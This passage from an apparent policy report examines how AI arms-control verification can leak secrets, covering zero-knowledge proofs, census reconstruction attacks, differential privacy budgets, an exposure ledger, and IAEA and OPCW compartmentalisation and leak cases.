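The finished proof takes up about 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 million bits, so only the cryptography, not the proof's size, protects a six-bit secret. The same is true of hashes, which are typically 256 bits long. If an operator hashed its parameter count alone, a rival could hash all 73 candidate sizes and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the count before hashing prevents this.

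Outsiders could seemingly infer more from the public metadata than the number of layers and the model's approximate scale, which are all that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say it reveals. The operator publishes hashes for every training step, so a rival could count the steps and time them. Each proof also includes a public running total of operations. A rival could subtract one total from a later one and divide by the number of steps between them to get the operations per step, which is about six times the active parameters multiplied by the tokens in a batch. The operator could prevent this calculation by hiding the total and proving only that it stayed below the limit. It could also publish the hashes in large groups on a fixed schedule.

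Some measures leak certain information by design. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes private proofs of which data went into a model, which still reveal whether the developer used undeclared data. A proof's usefulness also depends on what statement it proves. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed zero-knowledge proofs of inference using little compute.

Zero-knowledge proofs are further from use than trusted clusters. Existing systems handle models of up to about 13 billion parameters, and only for inference or single fine-tuning steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add roughly 2 to 10 per cent to training costs. The riskiest missing piece is a proof of backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how to adjust the parameters. They say nobody has demonstrated one for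 a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof in the chips' own arithmetic, because they also describe an earlier system that proved backpropagation for fine-tuning with approximate arithmetic. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, so it couldn't have verified Beam.

### When sound protections fail together

A package will probably use several of these protections, and the combination can fail even if each one works. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical project outside arms control, in which a national laboratory, a university, a hospital and a company train a shared AI model. The hospital's patient records stay in a sealed computing area. A protocol combines the partners' contributions so that only their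 average is visible to the central server. Tests check that the released model doesn't expose the company's secret formulations.

Even if all three protections hold, a partner could still work out whether the hospital took part in a given period by combining the released model, the public list of members and the time each training round took. That might reveal what the hospital was studying. Round times can depend on how many members take part. In an earlier experiment on a supercomputer, communication time per round rose from about 33 to 275 seconds as the number of participants grew to 96, mainly because participants had to wait for one another. This failure is plausible, but nobody has yet carried out the full inference.

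Kotevska and colleagues find such gaps with a register of confidentiality claims. Each claim must specify the asset, the observer, the channel through which the observer might learn about the asset, the disclosure that the parties permit, the guarantee, and the evidence for the guarantee. In the row for the hospital's participation, the guarantee column shows that nobody has deployed a guarantee.

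They also suggest four conditions under which three of the claims in their example would combine safely. In AI verification, these would require the following:

- **Separate views or a joint analysis.** Either no observer sees the output of more than one protection, or someone analyses everything that the observer sees together. A rival state that is also the verifier receives nearly every report, so only the joint analysis is realistic.
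- **No neglected metadata.** If one protection leaves something visible, such as timing, the parties have to limit it or include it when they test the others. The hospital example fails this condition.
- **No extra detail in later releases.** A report to one recipient must not contain more than an earlier release already permitted.
- **No shared random numbers or identifiers.** Records A and B in the masked-bit example break this condition, because the same coin toss affects both.

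These conditions are conjectures. Nobody has proved that they are enough, or found the weakest set that would be.

A register for an AI agreement might include the three claims below. The rival state is the observer in all of them.

| Asset | Channel | Permitted disclosure | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step time | Power meter's report | Whether large-scale training took place | Barrier releases one bit a day | Joint inspection of the meter |
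| Training specification | Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether compute stayed below the limit | Zero knowledge | Published security proof |
| Active parameters | All reports together | Size to within a factor of two | None | None |

The first two claims look sound. But if the operator publishes hashes at every training step, the rival can time them and learn the step time that the meter's barrier was meant to hide. The third claim fails if the operator also declares its batch size, which looks harmless alone. Suppose someone had extended the proof design to cover a model like Beam. Its public total would have risen by about 7.06 × 10^18 operations a step, and dividing that by six times a batch of 50.3 million tokens gives 23.4 billion active parameters. The rival wouldn't need a chip register, a utilisation log or a power meter. (The inputs come from Beam's published figures, so this shows only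 how the arithmetic would work.)

To use a register, the assessor checks that every secret has a claim and that every claim specifies all six elements, and records any gap as a remaining risk. Analysing the claims jointly is harder because each additional report doubles the number of possible combinations. Kotevska and colleagues reduce the work by examining only claims that share an observer or a channel, but this helps little when one rival state observes almost everything. The assessor can then score only pairs, triples and the whole package.

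The assessor should also read the evidence column carefully. Proof that a sealed computer ran the agreed program doesn't show that the program withheld the right information, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a guarantee holds. No one can prove that the list of channels is complete, so the assessor should reopen the register whenever the operator changes its equipment, software or reporting schedule.

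## Keeping total exposure under a limit over time

A one-bit report reveals little, but reports accumulate over an agreement that may last for years. The parties can also limit the total exposure of each secret and count how much every report adds to it. Statistics offices have the most experience with this problem, because they publish huge numbers of tables about the same people and companies. Their experience is a good reason to set a limit, but the best-known way of enforcing one works badly when there are only a few operators.

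### Why repeated answers are dangerous

In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that even inaccurate answers can reveal a database's contents if there are enough of them. Suppose a database records whether each of *n* people has a certain disease. An attacker knows everything else about these people and can ask how many members of any group have the disease. The database's owner adds an error of at most 5 per cent of *n* to each answer. An attacker who asks about every possible group can still correctly work out the disease status of at least 80 per cent of the people, as Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*.

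The attacker considers every possible list of who is ill, discards any list whose counts differ from an answer by more than 5 per cent of *n*, and picks any list that remains. That list is wrong about at most 20 per cent of the people. If it were wrong about more, it would wrongly mark more than 10 per cent as healthy or more than 10 per cent as ill. For that group of people, the list's count and the true count would differ by more than 10 per cent of *n*. But each count is within 5 per cent of *n* from the answer the attacker received, so the two can differ by at most 10 per cent of *n*.

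This attack is impractical, since even 100 people form about 10^30 groups. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to *n*, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation. But it works only if the errors are well below √*n*. For 10,000 people, they must be much smaller than 100 people, or 1 per cent.

Verification reports can overlap in the same way. Suppose an operator reports every day how many of the last thirty days its site spent training a model. Comparing consecutive totals can reveal what the site did on individual days. If the total rises by one from Monday to Tuesday, the site was training on Tuesday and was not training thirty days earlier. A rival that knows the site was idle for its first thirty days can work out every later day by subtraction.

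A set of statistics doesn't necessarily give away the data behind it. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that Dinur and Nissim assumed a strict limit on the errors, and that many databases may fit the same published figures. Whether they do has to be checked case by case, as the US Census Bureau did for its own tables.

### The reconstruction of the 2010 census

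The US Census Bureau's 2010 census file has 308.7 million records, one for each person counted. To protect people's privacy, the Bureau swapped some households between places. It considered the swapped file too sensitive to publish but thought totals calculated from it were safe, so it published more than 150 billion of them. Many were for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident.

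Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption using 34 of the 180 sets of tables. For each block, they looked for a list of residents, with each person's sex, age, race and ethnicity, that matched all the tables they used. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, is simple enough to reconstruct by hand. One table shows a single resident, who is white. A second shows a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows nobody Hispanic. Together they give the man's full record, which no single table contains. For larger blocks, the researchers used software that solves equations in whole numbers.

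They also calculated how much two lists could differ and still fit the same tables. With most adults' ages given in bands of up to five years, only one list was possible in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Without two of the tables, both about race, the figure would have been 82.9 million, so those two tables made another 14.3 million records certain.

These records had no names, so the researchers added them by matching on block, sex and age, first to commercial databases from the time and then to the Bureau's own more accurate information. They then inferred each named person's race and ethnicity and checked the result against the original census answers. For comparison, they also guessed in two ways, by always choosing the most common group in the block and by choosing at random in proportion to each group's size.

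| People and matching data | Correct using reconstruction | Correct guessing the commonest group | Correct guessing in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| People who stand out, accurate data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The people in the last row live in blocks with only one possible list, are the only residents of their sex and age band there, and don't belong to the block's most common racial and ethnic group. There are about 3.4 million such people, and the attack produced an inference for 2.4 million of them.

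Critics had already challenged earlier versions of these results. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues' calculation shows that only one reconstruction fits in 70 per cent of blocks, and that no more than 20.1 per cent of all records could differ between solutions. The demographer Steven Ruggles objected that counting matches means nothing without a comparison with random guessing. The table supports him for the population as a whole, since guessing the most common group did about as well as the reconstruction, or better, and failed only for people who differ from their neighbours.

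Another objection is that the danger is theoretical. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. This is a fair reason to doubt that the problem was urgent, though a successful attacker might not have announced it.

Aggregation protected typical people, about whom anyone could have guessed correctly anyway, but failed to protect unusual ones. This part of the finding survives these objections, and it is the part that matters for AI because a leading AI company is unusual by definition. The last row of the table is therefore a better guide to such a company's position than the first.

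Blocking reconstruction doesn't protect everyone. As Cohen and colleagues note, an office could defeat Dinur and Nissim's attack by answering every question from a random half of its records, but it might then reveal everything about the people in that half. For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted a system based on a stricter standard, differential privacy. When it applied this system to the 2010 data, the accuracy of the reconstruction attack on the census for people who stand out fell from 95.2 to 21.8 per cent, about the same as guessing in proportion. Swapping half of all homes reduced it only to 77.9 per cent.

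### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy limits how much the published results can depend on any one person. Take two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A procedure satisfies the standard if, for every possible set of results,

probability with the first database ≤ e^ε × probability with the second + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the probabilities may differ, so a smaller value means stronger protection. The second parameter, δ (delta), allows a tiny chance that the protection fails, and it can be zero.

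If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than 1.105 times as likely with one database as with the other. A rival who thought a yes-or-no fact about someone was equally likely to be true or false could become at most 52.5 per cent sure of it. That limit rises to 73 per cent when ε is 1 and to 99.3 per cent when ε is 5. These limits hold whatever else the rival knows.

The usual way to meet the standard is to add random noise. For a count of people, where one person changes the answer by at most one, the noise has an average size of 1/ε. An ε of 0.1 therefore makes the count wrong by ten people on average.

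Each new release uses up more of the protection. The simple rule, called basic composition, is that the epsilons add up, so *k* releases have a total of at most *k*ε. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) traces a form of this rule to the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy. It credits Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan with the advanced composition theorem, which usually gives a smaller total for a long series of releases. In the version in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), if each release has a δ of zero,

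total ε = ε × √(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

where δ is now the chance of failure that the parties accept for the whole series. The first term grows with the square root of *k* because the noise sometimes points towards the truth and sometimes away from it, so the releases partly cancel out.

Suppose a meter gives one reading a day for a year, each with an ε of 0.1. By simple addition, the total is 365 × 0.1 = 36.5. With a δ of one in a million, the advanced rule gives

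0.1 × √(2 × 365 × 13.8) + 36.5 × 0.105 = 10.0 + 3.8 = 13.9 (before rounding)

Neither total guarantees much protection. A limit of 13.9 would allow a rival to go from even odds to about a million to one. The advanced rule also somewhat overestimates total exposure. In the cases that *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) plots, its totals are 30 to 40 per cent higher than those from the best possible rule. But even the best rule gives a little over 10 here, which still allows odds of tens of thousands to one.

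The operator could add more noise to each reading or give fewer readings.

| Readings a year | ε of each reading | Total by simple addition | Total by the advanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 0.1 | 36.5 | 13.9 |
| 52 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 365 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 1.0 |

Both rules are valid, so the operator can use whichever total is lower. Monthly readings reduce the total to 1.2. Daily readings can also reach a total of about 1, but only with ten times as much noise in each reading.

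These totals are upper limits, and the actual leak is usually smaller. Suppose a device answers the same yes-or-no question every day and tells the truth 52.5 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an ε of 0.1. A rival that goes with the majority of a year's answers will be right about 83 per cent of the time, up from 52.5 per cent with a single answer. Those odds are still far below a million to one.

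### Why noise suits AI verification poorly

Differential privacy hides one contributor among many. Abowd and colleagues illustrate this with Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 per cent of residents described themselves as white in 2020. Anyone can infer that a particular resident is probably white, but this doesn't violate her privacy, because the inference would be just as good if she had never responded. Differential privacy protects only the information that the statistics reveal because they include her record. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which Near, Darais and colleagues wrote for the US standards agency NIST, likewise describes a useful analysis as one that reveals something about a population.

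In AI verification, the data may come from a single operator rather than a population, and removing that operator's data would leave nothing to report. The verifier wants to learn a fact about the operator, often the same fact the operator wants to hide or one close to it. In the example of the device that answers truthfully 52.5 per cent of the time, the verifier gets the same answers as the rival, so after a year it too has only an 83 per cent chance of being right. Reaching 99 per cent would take about six years of answers, and by then the rival would be just as sure.

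Noise can still help if a violation would be much larger than the detail the operator wants to hide. Suppose a trusted device counts the chips at a site and adds noise before reporting, and the operator wants to hide differences of up to 2,000 chips. With an ε of 1, the noise shifts the count by 2,000 chips on average. A verifier looking for 20,000 extra chips could set its alarm at 10,000 and be wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A verifier looking for 2,000 extra chips would be wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

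The device should also keep reporting the same noisy figure until the count changes. If it added new noise every day, a rival could average the reports and remove most of the noise.

Adding noise can also be politically difficult. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to the statistics they publish. Under the order, accurate information is a primary objective, and both offices are to prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) and withhold figures only as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), the Census Bureau's leaders read the ban as covering data swapping and methods like differential privacy. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many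 data experts think the ban makes it harder, or even impossible, to publish useful local data and still protect people.

The ban suggests that a government may refuse to rely on deliberately inaccurate figures, and a state checking a rival's compliance would have more reason to refuse than a user of census data does. The ban doesn't show that coarsening is safer. The 2010 tables were already coarse, and their age bands didn't stop the reconstruction.

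### How statistics offices protect companies

Business statistics are a closer comparison, because a few companies often dominate an industry. Statistical offices mostly protect these figures without adding noise. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that the Bureau already protects most of its economic indicators by suppression, which means withholding figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had planned to add noise to data from its company surveys, but after the order it chose aggregation and rounding.

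Offices commonly use three rules to decide which totals they can publish. A minimum count requires a total to cover at least a certain number of companies, often three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure and find the other's. A dominance rule withholds a total if one or two companies account for most of it. A related version withholds a total if the second-largest company could use it to estimate the largest company's figure too closely, for example to within 10 per cent. The third rule withholds further figures if someone could use them to calculate one already withheld.

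In an invented example, three AI operators in a region have 60,000, 30,000 and 2,000 chips, and a treaty body wants to publish the total of 92,000. The total meets a minimum count of three operators. But the second-largest operator can subtract its own 30,000 chips and conclude that the largest has at most 62,000, which is within 4 per cent of the truth. The two largest operators own 98 per cent of the chips, so the total would fail any ordinary dominance rule.

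The body therefore withholds it. But if the body publishes 240,000 for the only other region and 332,000 for both together, anyone can subtract to get the withheld figure of 92,000. It has to withhold one of those two figures too, even though neither is sensitive alone. In a table that divides chips by both region and model, the body usually has to withhold at least one other figure in the same row and another in the same column.

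These rules assume that companies don't share their figures with one another, which is a poor assumption if a government can see several companies' records. Suppose the two smaller operators are in the same rival state. That state can subtract their 32,000 chips from the total of 92,000 and learn that the largest operator has exactly 60,000. An AI agreement should therefore treat operators as a single contributor if one government can see all their records. If the only parties are the United States and China, this leaves two contributors, and each state can subtract its own figure from any exact joint total to get the other's.

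Totals can also become revealing over time. If the three operators' total rises from 92,000 to 104,000 chips in the next quarter, and the trade press reports that only the largest operator bought chips, anyone comparing the two totals can infer that it bought 12,000. An office that checks each quarter's table separately would miss this.

Even a total that is safe to disclose describes only the group. It could show that a region stayed below a shared limit on chips, but if the region went over, the total could not show which operator broke the rules.

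### A proposed exposure ledger

An AI agreement could keep a ledger that combines a budget for total exposure with the statistics offices' practice of checking each release against earlier ones. The ledger is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried one in AI verification.

The ledger would have a separate account for each secret and each rival. The limit would say how precisely the rival may learn the secret, for instance a model's active parameters to within a factor of 1.5. Each entry would record:

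- what the report contains, how precise it is and when it arrives
- who receives it
- which secrets it could help reveal
- its charge, and the assumptions behind the charge
- who approved it, and when they must review it

Each report counts against the limit by the bits of exposure it adds, given everything the rival already has. In the Beam example, the rival can initially estimate the active parameters to within a factor of 2.83, so a limit set at a factor of 1.5 allows about 1.4 bits of added exposure.

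| Report requested | Charge in bits | Total if released | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and slow, dated power readings | 0.6 | 0.6 | Approve |
| Step time | 0.1 | 0.7 | Approve |
| Utilisation log | 0.3 | 1.0 | Approve |
| Token count | 2.3 | 3.3 | Refuse |

If the verifier had asked for the token count before the utilisation log, the count would have used only 0.4 bits of the limit, and the log would have been refused instead. The parties should therefore calculate how many bits a whole year's planned reports would use before the first one goes out, and let the verifier choose the combination it needs most. If they can't agree on how many bits to count for a pass/fail report, they can count its full size, which is never too low.

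#### Approving reports

The verifier would request a report, the operator's engineers would propose a charge against the exposure limit, and the verifier's experts would check it. The panel that rules on objections could settle disagreements. Routine reports would need approval only once a year, as a schedule. Very small charges could go through automatically, but their yearly total would need a cap so that a verifier couldn't split one revealing request into many harmless-looking ones.

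The charges should normally be based on what the rival is presumed to know, not on the operator's real figures. Otherwise, the rival would learn from a surprisingly high charge that the model was unusual. If the real figures matter, the operator can give them to the panel in a sealed filing.

Part of each budget, perhaps a fifth, should stay in reserve for investigating failed checks. An operator might try to use up the budget early to block later checks, so anything it discloses voluntarily should not count against the verifier's budget.

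#### Retiring secrets

Most of the secrets in an AI agreement lose their value within a few years, so each account should have a closing date from the start. The operator can extend that date by showing that the secret is still valuable. The account should close early if the operator publishes the information, as Reflection did for Beam.

When an account is closed, the old secret becomes part of what the rival knows, and it may help reveal a newer one. Suppose Reflection trains another model on a similar cluster for a similar time. Beam's published figures give a ratio of about 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the rival expects the new model's ratio to be within a factor of two of that. With only the chip register and slow power readings, the rival could then estimate the new model's active parameters to within a factor of about 1.6. Those two records would use up about 1.2 bits of the 1.4-bit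 budget, twice as much as they did for Beam.

For the same reason, the parties shouldn't reset an account to zero every January. The rival still has last year's reports. A new model should get a new account, but its first charges have to reflect the old reports.

#### Reassessing the package

The parties should recalculate every open account at least once a year, and sooner if any of the following happens:

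- The verifier asks for a new measure, or someone changes a meter's speed, a report's precision or its schedule.
- The operator changes its chips, its training method or the number of jobs at a site.
- A leak, a company announcement or a new public database gives rivals more background knowledge.
- Researchers publish a better way to extract or combine information from the records.
- An operator leaves the agreement or merges with another, so that a joint total covers fewer contributors.
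- An investigation reveals more than its reserve allowed.

If a recalculation puts an account over its limit, the operator can't take back the old reports. The parties can only make later reports less detailed, stop them, or agree to a higher limit. This is a good reason to set the first year's limits below what the operator could tolerate.

The charges rest on assumptions that may be wrong, so the parties should also test them. Once a year, a team that doesn't know the answer could try to work out a retired secret from the reports released while it was still valuable. If the team's estimates are consistently closer than the ledger predicted, the charges are too low and the open accounts need correcting. Abowd and colleagues compare their study to tests in which companies hire people to break into their computer systems. The Census Bureau learned how much its 2010 tables revealed only years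 after publishing them, so the parties to an AI agreement should run their first test before the reports begin, using an old model's records.

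## Deciding who may combine the records

The limits described so far assume that a rival sees every record the verifier receives. An agreement can also change who sees which records. Two records that would reveal a secret together may be harmless if different people hold them and never share what they contain. Separating records in this way is called compartmentalisation.

In the masked-bit example, one inspector could hold record A and another record B, so that neither learns anything about the secret. But if the verifier needs to know that bit, for instance because it shows whether a company has started a forbidden training run, keeping the records apart makes the inspection fail. Verifiers often catch cheating by checking one source against another, so separating the records can protect a cheater as well as an honest operator.

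### Two inspectors who see nothing wrong

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP. An operator declares that a site has 10,000 chips, the same model as in the opening example, and draws a steady 21 megawatts. One inspector counts 10,000 chips and matches their serial numbers to the register. Another confirms that nobody has tampered with the meter and that it reads 21 megawatts. Each reports that the figure they checked was accurate.

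Anyone with both figures would notice that 10,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each, draw only 14 of the 21 megawatts. The other 7 megawatts could run 5,000 more chips in a hall that the first inspector never saw. In ninety days at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the limit. The gap is a good reason to search the building, but it isn't proof, since inefficient cooling might explain some of it and energy is only a loose guide to hidden computing.

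For an honest operator, the same division gives away the training compute, as in the opening example.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors handle the conflict

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for its agreements with states. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also forbids the agency to pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except its Board of Governors and staff who need the information for their work. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors study its most sensitive designs on the state's premises.

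*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts inside the agency compare three streams of information: what a state declares, what inspectors find, and everything else, including open sources and information that states supply about one another. For example, they compare the amounts in a facility's itemised list of its nuclear material with inspectors' own data to calculate a figure for material unaccounted for, which is much like the unexplained chip-hours in compute accounting. The analysts reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

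The IAEA's open-source database collects news, journal articles, social media posts and company announcements twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Each analyst maintains the entries for certain countries but can use the whole database. On this account, the agency relies much more on excluding outsiders than on limiting what each of its own analysts can see.

Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of this kind for AI. It would help rivals as well as verifiers, because some of the records would already be linked. Krawec also suggests confidential hardware inventories, but rates them less feasible because there is no central body yet to receive them.

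The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more detailed rules. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff share confidential information only with colleagues who need to know it. They store files in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility, as far as effective inspection allows. This would protect AI facilities less, because the number of chips or the power draw could identify a large data centre. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only at one site can stay locked up there. But the OPCW routinely sends each state's declarations to all the other member states, so that they can judge whether it is complying.

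The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sets three levels of classification: restricted, protected and highly protected. Classification depends on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else. The level determines how carefully staff must handle a file, but not who may read it, and nobody gets access by rank alone. A state can classify what it hands over, but can't use secrecy to conceal a violation.

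The policy also has an explicit rule about the mosaic effect. Staff who write a report from several sources must classify it at least as highly as the most sensitive source, and higher if the combination is more sensitive than any single source. The rule is sensible, but it applies only when someone writes the combined document. It doesn't stop an analyst from reading several less sensitive files and combining them mentally.

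### Leaks and accusations

In May 2019, a website published an engineering assessment of two cylinders found in Douma, Syria, after an alleged chemical attack. It looked like an official document, but an inspector had produced it without authorisation, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The inspector had played a minor part in the investigation and had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' assessments of the cylinders.

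The team leader had told the inspector not to contact outsiders. The inspector recruited university professors anyway, told them that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive that supposedly held only public material. A forensic examination found highly protected files on it. Another inspector left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done, but kept approaching former colleagues to discuss the case. The investigators couldn't establish who had given the assessment to the website.

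This is the OPCW's own account. The OPCW appointed outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people, but neither inspector cooperated. Russian and Syrian supporters hailed both inspectors as whistle-blowers, according to the news report *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*.

Whoever was right about Douma, the case shows two weaknesses of compartmentalisation. First, a need-to-know rule would not have kept the highly protected information about the cylinders from the first inspector, because the OPCW had assigned that inspector to catalogue it. Second, the inspector drew a conclusion from only part of the evidence. Separating records makes such conclusions more likely. It also makes them harder to rebut, because the organisation can't show its critics the rest of the evidence.

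Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report* recounts that the Associated Press obtained a document in 2015 about how Iranian experts would collect samples at the Parchin military site, and that Iran's ambassador protested to the IAEA. Confidential reports still reach journalists, and Sentinel Colorado carried details from one in 2026.

Iran has since made more serious accusations. Its nuclear chief said only the IAEA had information about the location of the first plant hit in the US and Israeli strikes of June 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025). In September 2026, the state news agency IRNA reported Iran's claim that earlier confidentiality breaches at the IAEA had helped saboteurs, in *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026).

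These claims come from a government in open conflict with the agency, and foreign intelligence services could have found the plant in other ways. Alvira argues in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that Iran is using the attacks to deflect attention from its own long-standing safeguards problems.

Lost trust can still make cheating harder to detect, whether or not the accusations are true. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* reports that Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. It also reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, admitted that the agency could no longer see what Iran was doing and might never restore continuous knowledge of its programme. The strikes were probably the main cause of the suspension, but a state that believes inspectors' files help its enemies choose targets has a strong reason to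 keep inspectors out.

An inspected state may also spy on the inspectors. Grossi said in June 2025 that Iran had secretly obtained and analysed sensitive agency documents some years earlier, and an agency report cited "conclusive evidence" of this, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). A cheating state could learn from an inspectorate's combined files what the inspectors suspect and what they have missed.

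### Sharing everything or only a conclusion

The most open proposal for AI is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks), published it that November. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and set up a technical body to receive declarations, chip registers and inspection results. Under Article X, this body would give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered.

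Scher and colleagues expect both states to insist on drawing conclusions from their own analysis, because neither trusts the other. Two independent efforts alongside the technical body's work would also provide a backup if one missed something. The technical body wouldn't have its own intelligence service, so it would depend on the states' services, and the states would lose little autonomy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information but consider a race to superintelligence much worse.

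This reasoning fits their treaty better than most others. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would make many secrets about training less valuable, since nobody could legally use them to build a larger model. Even Beam, whose first stage took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal. If an agreement let leading companies keep training under a higher limit, each state would learn detailed information about its competitor's newest models under the same rule.

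The draft protects some records. Technical staff could view training code and data only under supervision, with their access logged, and inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices. The technical body would test models in its own facilities or monitored ones, and states might receive only a summary of the results. But the body could demand saved copies of a model. Read literally, Article X would require sending those copies, including the weights, to both governments, while Article XIII would deny states access to models they didn't train. Negotiators would need to say which article takes priority.

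The chip register would list the locations of all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, most of which would be far too small to recognise from a satellite. The draft also allows states, as a last resort, to destroy hardware used to develop superintelligence. After Iran's accusations, some governments would hesitate to hand over such a list. The rule is also lopsided, because a French operator's records would go to the United States and China, but France would have no matching right to their records.

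Baker and colleagues' trusted clusters and Cankaya's sealed room would instead combine the records in a jointly controlled facility and release only a conclusion. In the two inspectors' case, the facility would receive the chip count and the meter reading, do the division, and report only whether the site drew more power than its declared chips could use, without showing either state the figures.

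The drawback is that the parties can use such a facility only for questions they have agreed on. An IAEA analyst who reads about an odd shipment can go back to the inspection data and look for an explanation, but no one can use a sealed facility to follow up a hunch. Each state also has to accept a conclusion that it can't check with its own methods, which Scher and colleagues think neither would do.

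If an agreement lets frontier training continue, a reasonable compromise is to combine the records in the joint facility by default. If a check fails, analysts from both states could see only the raw records behind that check. Unfiltered sharing is easier to defend under a near-total ban, because a missed violation would be more serious and the secrets in the records would matter less.

### Rules for holding the records

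#### Separate teams

Dividing inspectors by site does little for secrecy, because most of the records that reveal a model's size come from the same site. It also makes a run spread over two sites easier to hide. If each site performed 6 × 10^24 operations, each team would report a total below 10^25, although the whole run used 1.2 × 10^25.

Dividing the records among teams by type protects more. In the Beam example, anyone who held the other records could estimate the number of active parameters roughly, and adding the token count made the estimate close. Giving the count to a different team would keep the estimate rough. This fails if both teams report to the same government.

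How much detection suffers depends on which checks need the separated records. It therefore makes sense to build each team around a check:

| Check | Records the team needs together | Records it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Are there undeclared chips at a site? | Chip register, power readings | Token count, staff list |
| Did a run stay below the compute limit? | Chip register, dated power readings, utilisation log | Token count, batch size |
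| Did two sites share one run? | Dates and step times from both sites | Staff list, evaluation scores |
| Did researchers work on a banned topic? | Staff list, interviews | Power readings, chip register |

Teams like these should catch the kinds of cheating that the parties foresaw, but they may miss others. If the approved checks use 30 of the 190 pairs in a package of 20 measures, nobody looks at the other 160, and a cheater who knows the list can try to keep any contradictions within those. The joint facility could test ten of the unused pairs for contradictions each quarter, chosen at random without repeats. That would cover all 160 in four years, so a violation that showed up in only one pair would go unnoticed for about two years on average. This is too slow to stop a training run, but the testing might deter one.

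#### Joint custody

Under joint custody, nobody can open the raw records without keys from both sides. This prevents either state from combining them secretly, but it also lets a cheating operator's government block an investigation by withholding its key. A third keyholder would help if any two keys could open the records, but the operator's side would then have to trust the third party not to side with the verifier too readily.

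The records can also stay at the operator's site, as the most sensitive nuclear designs can. The verifier then needs a way to detect changes, such as a hash taken when the operator stored the records. A hash would reveal a missing or altered file but couldn't restore it, so the agreement should treat missing records as a failed check.

#### Access logs

The OPCW records which staff member saw each confidential file and when. This log deters casual browsing and helps investigators trace a leak. An AI inspectorate could also use such a log to calculate what each analyst could infer from the files they have already seen. The system could then require a supervisor's approval before an analyst opened a file that, combined with those, would reveal something sensitive.

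Approval to combine records takes time, and an analyst may not be able to explain a suspicion before seeing the file. The logs are also sensitive, because an operator that could read them would learn which of its records had attracted attention. The logs should therefore go to an independent auditor.

The OPCW also notifies a state at least thirty days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that state. This notice period would be slow for AI. The first stage of Beam's training took 21.9 days, so a similar run could start and finish while a newly assigned specialist waited for access.

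#### Deletion dates

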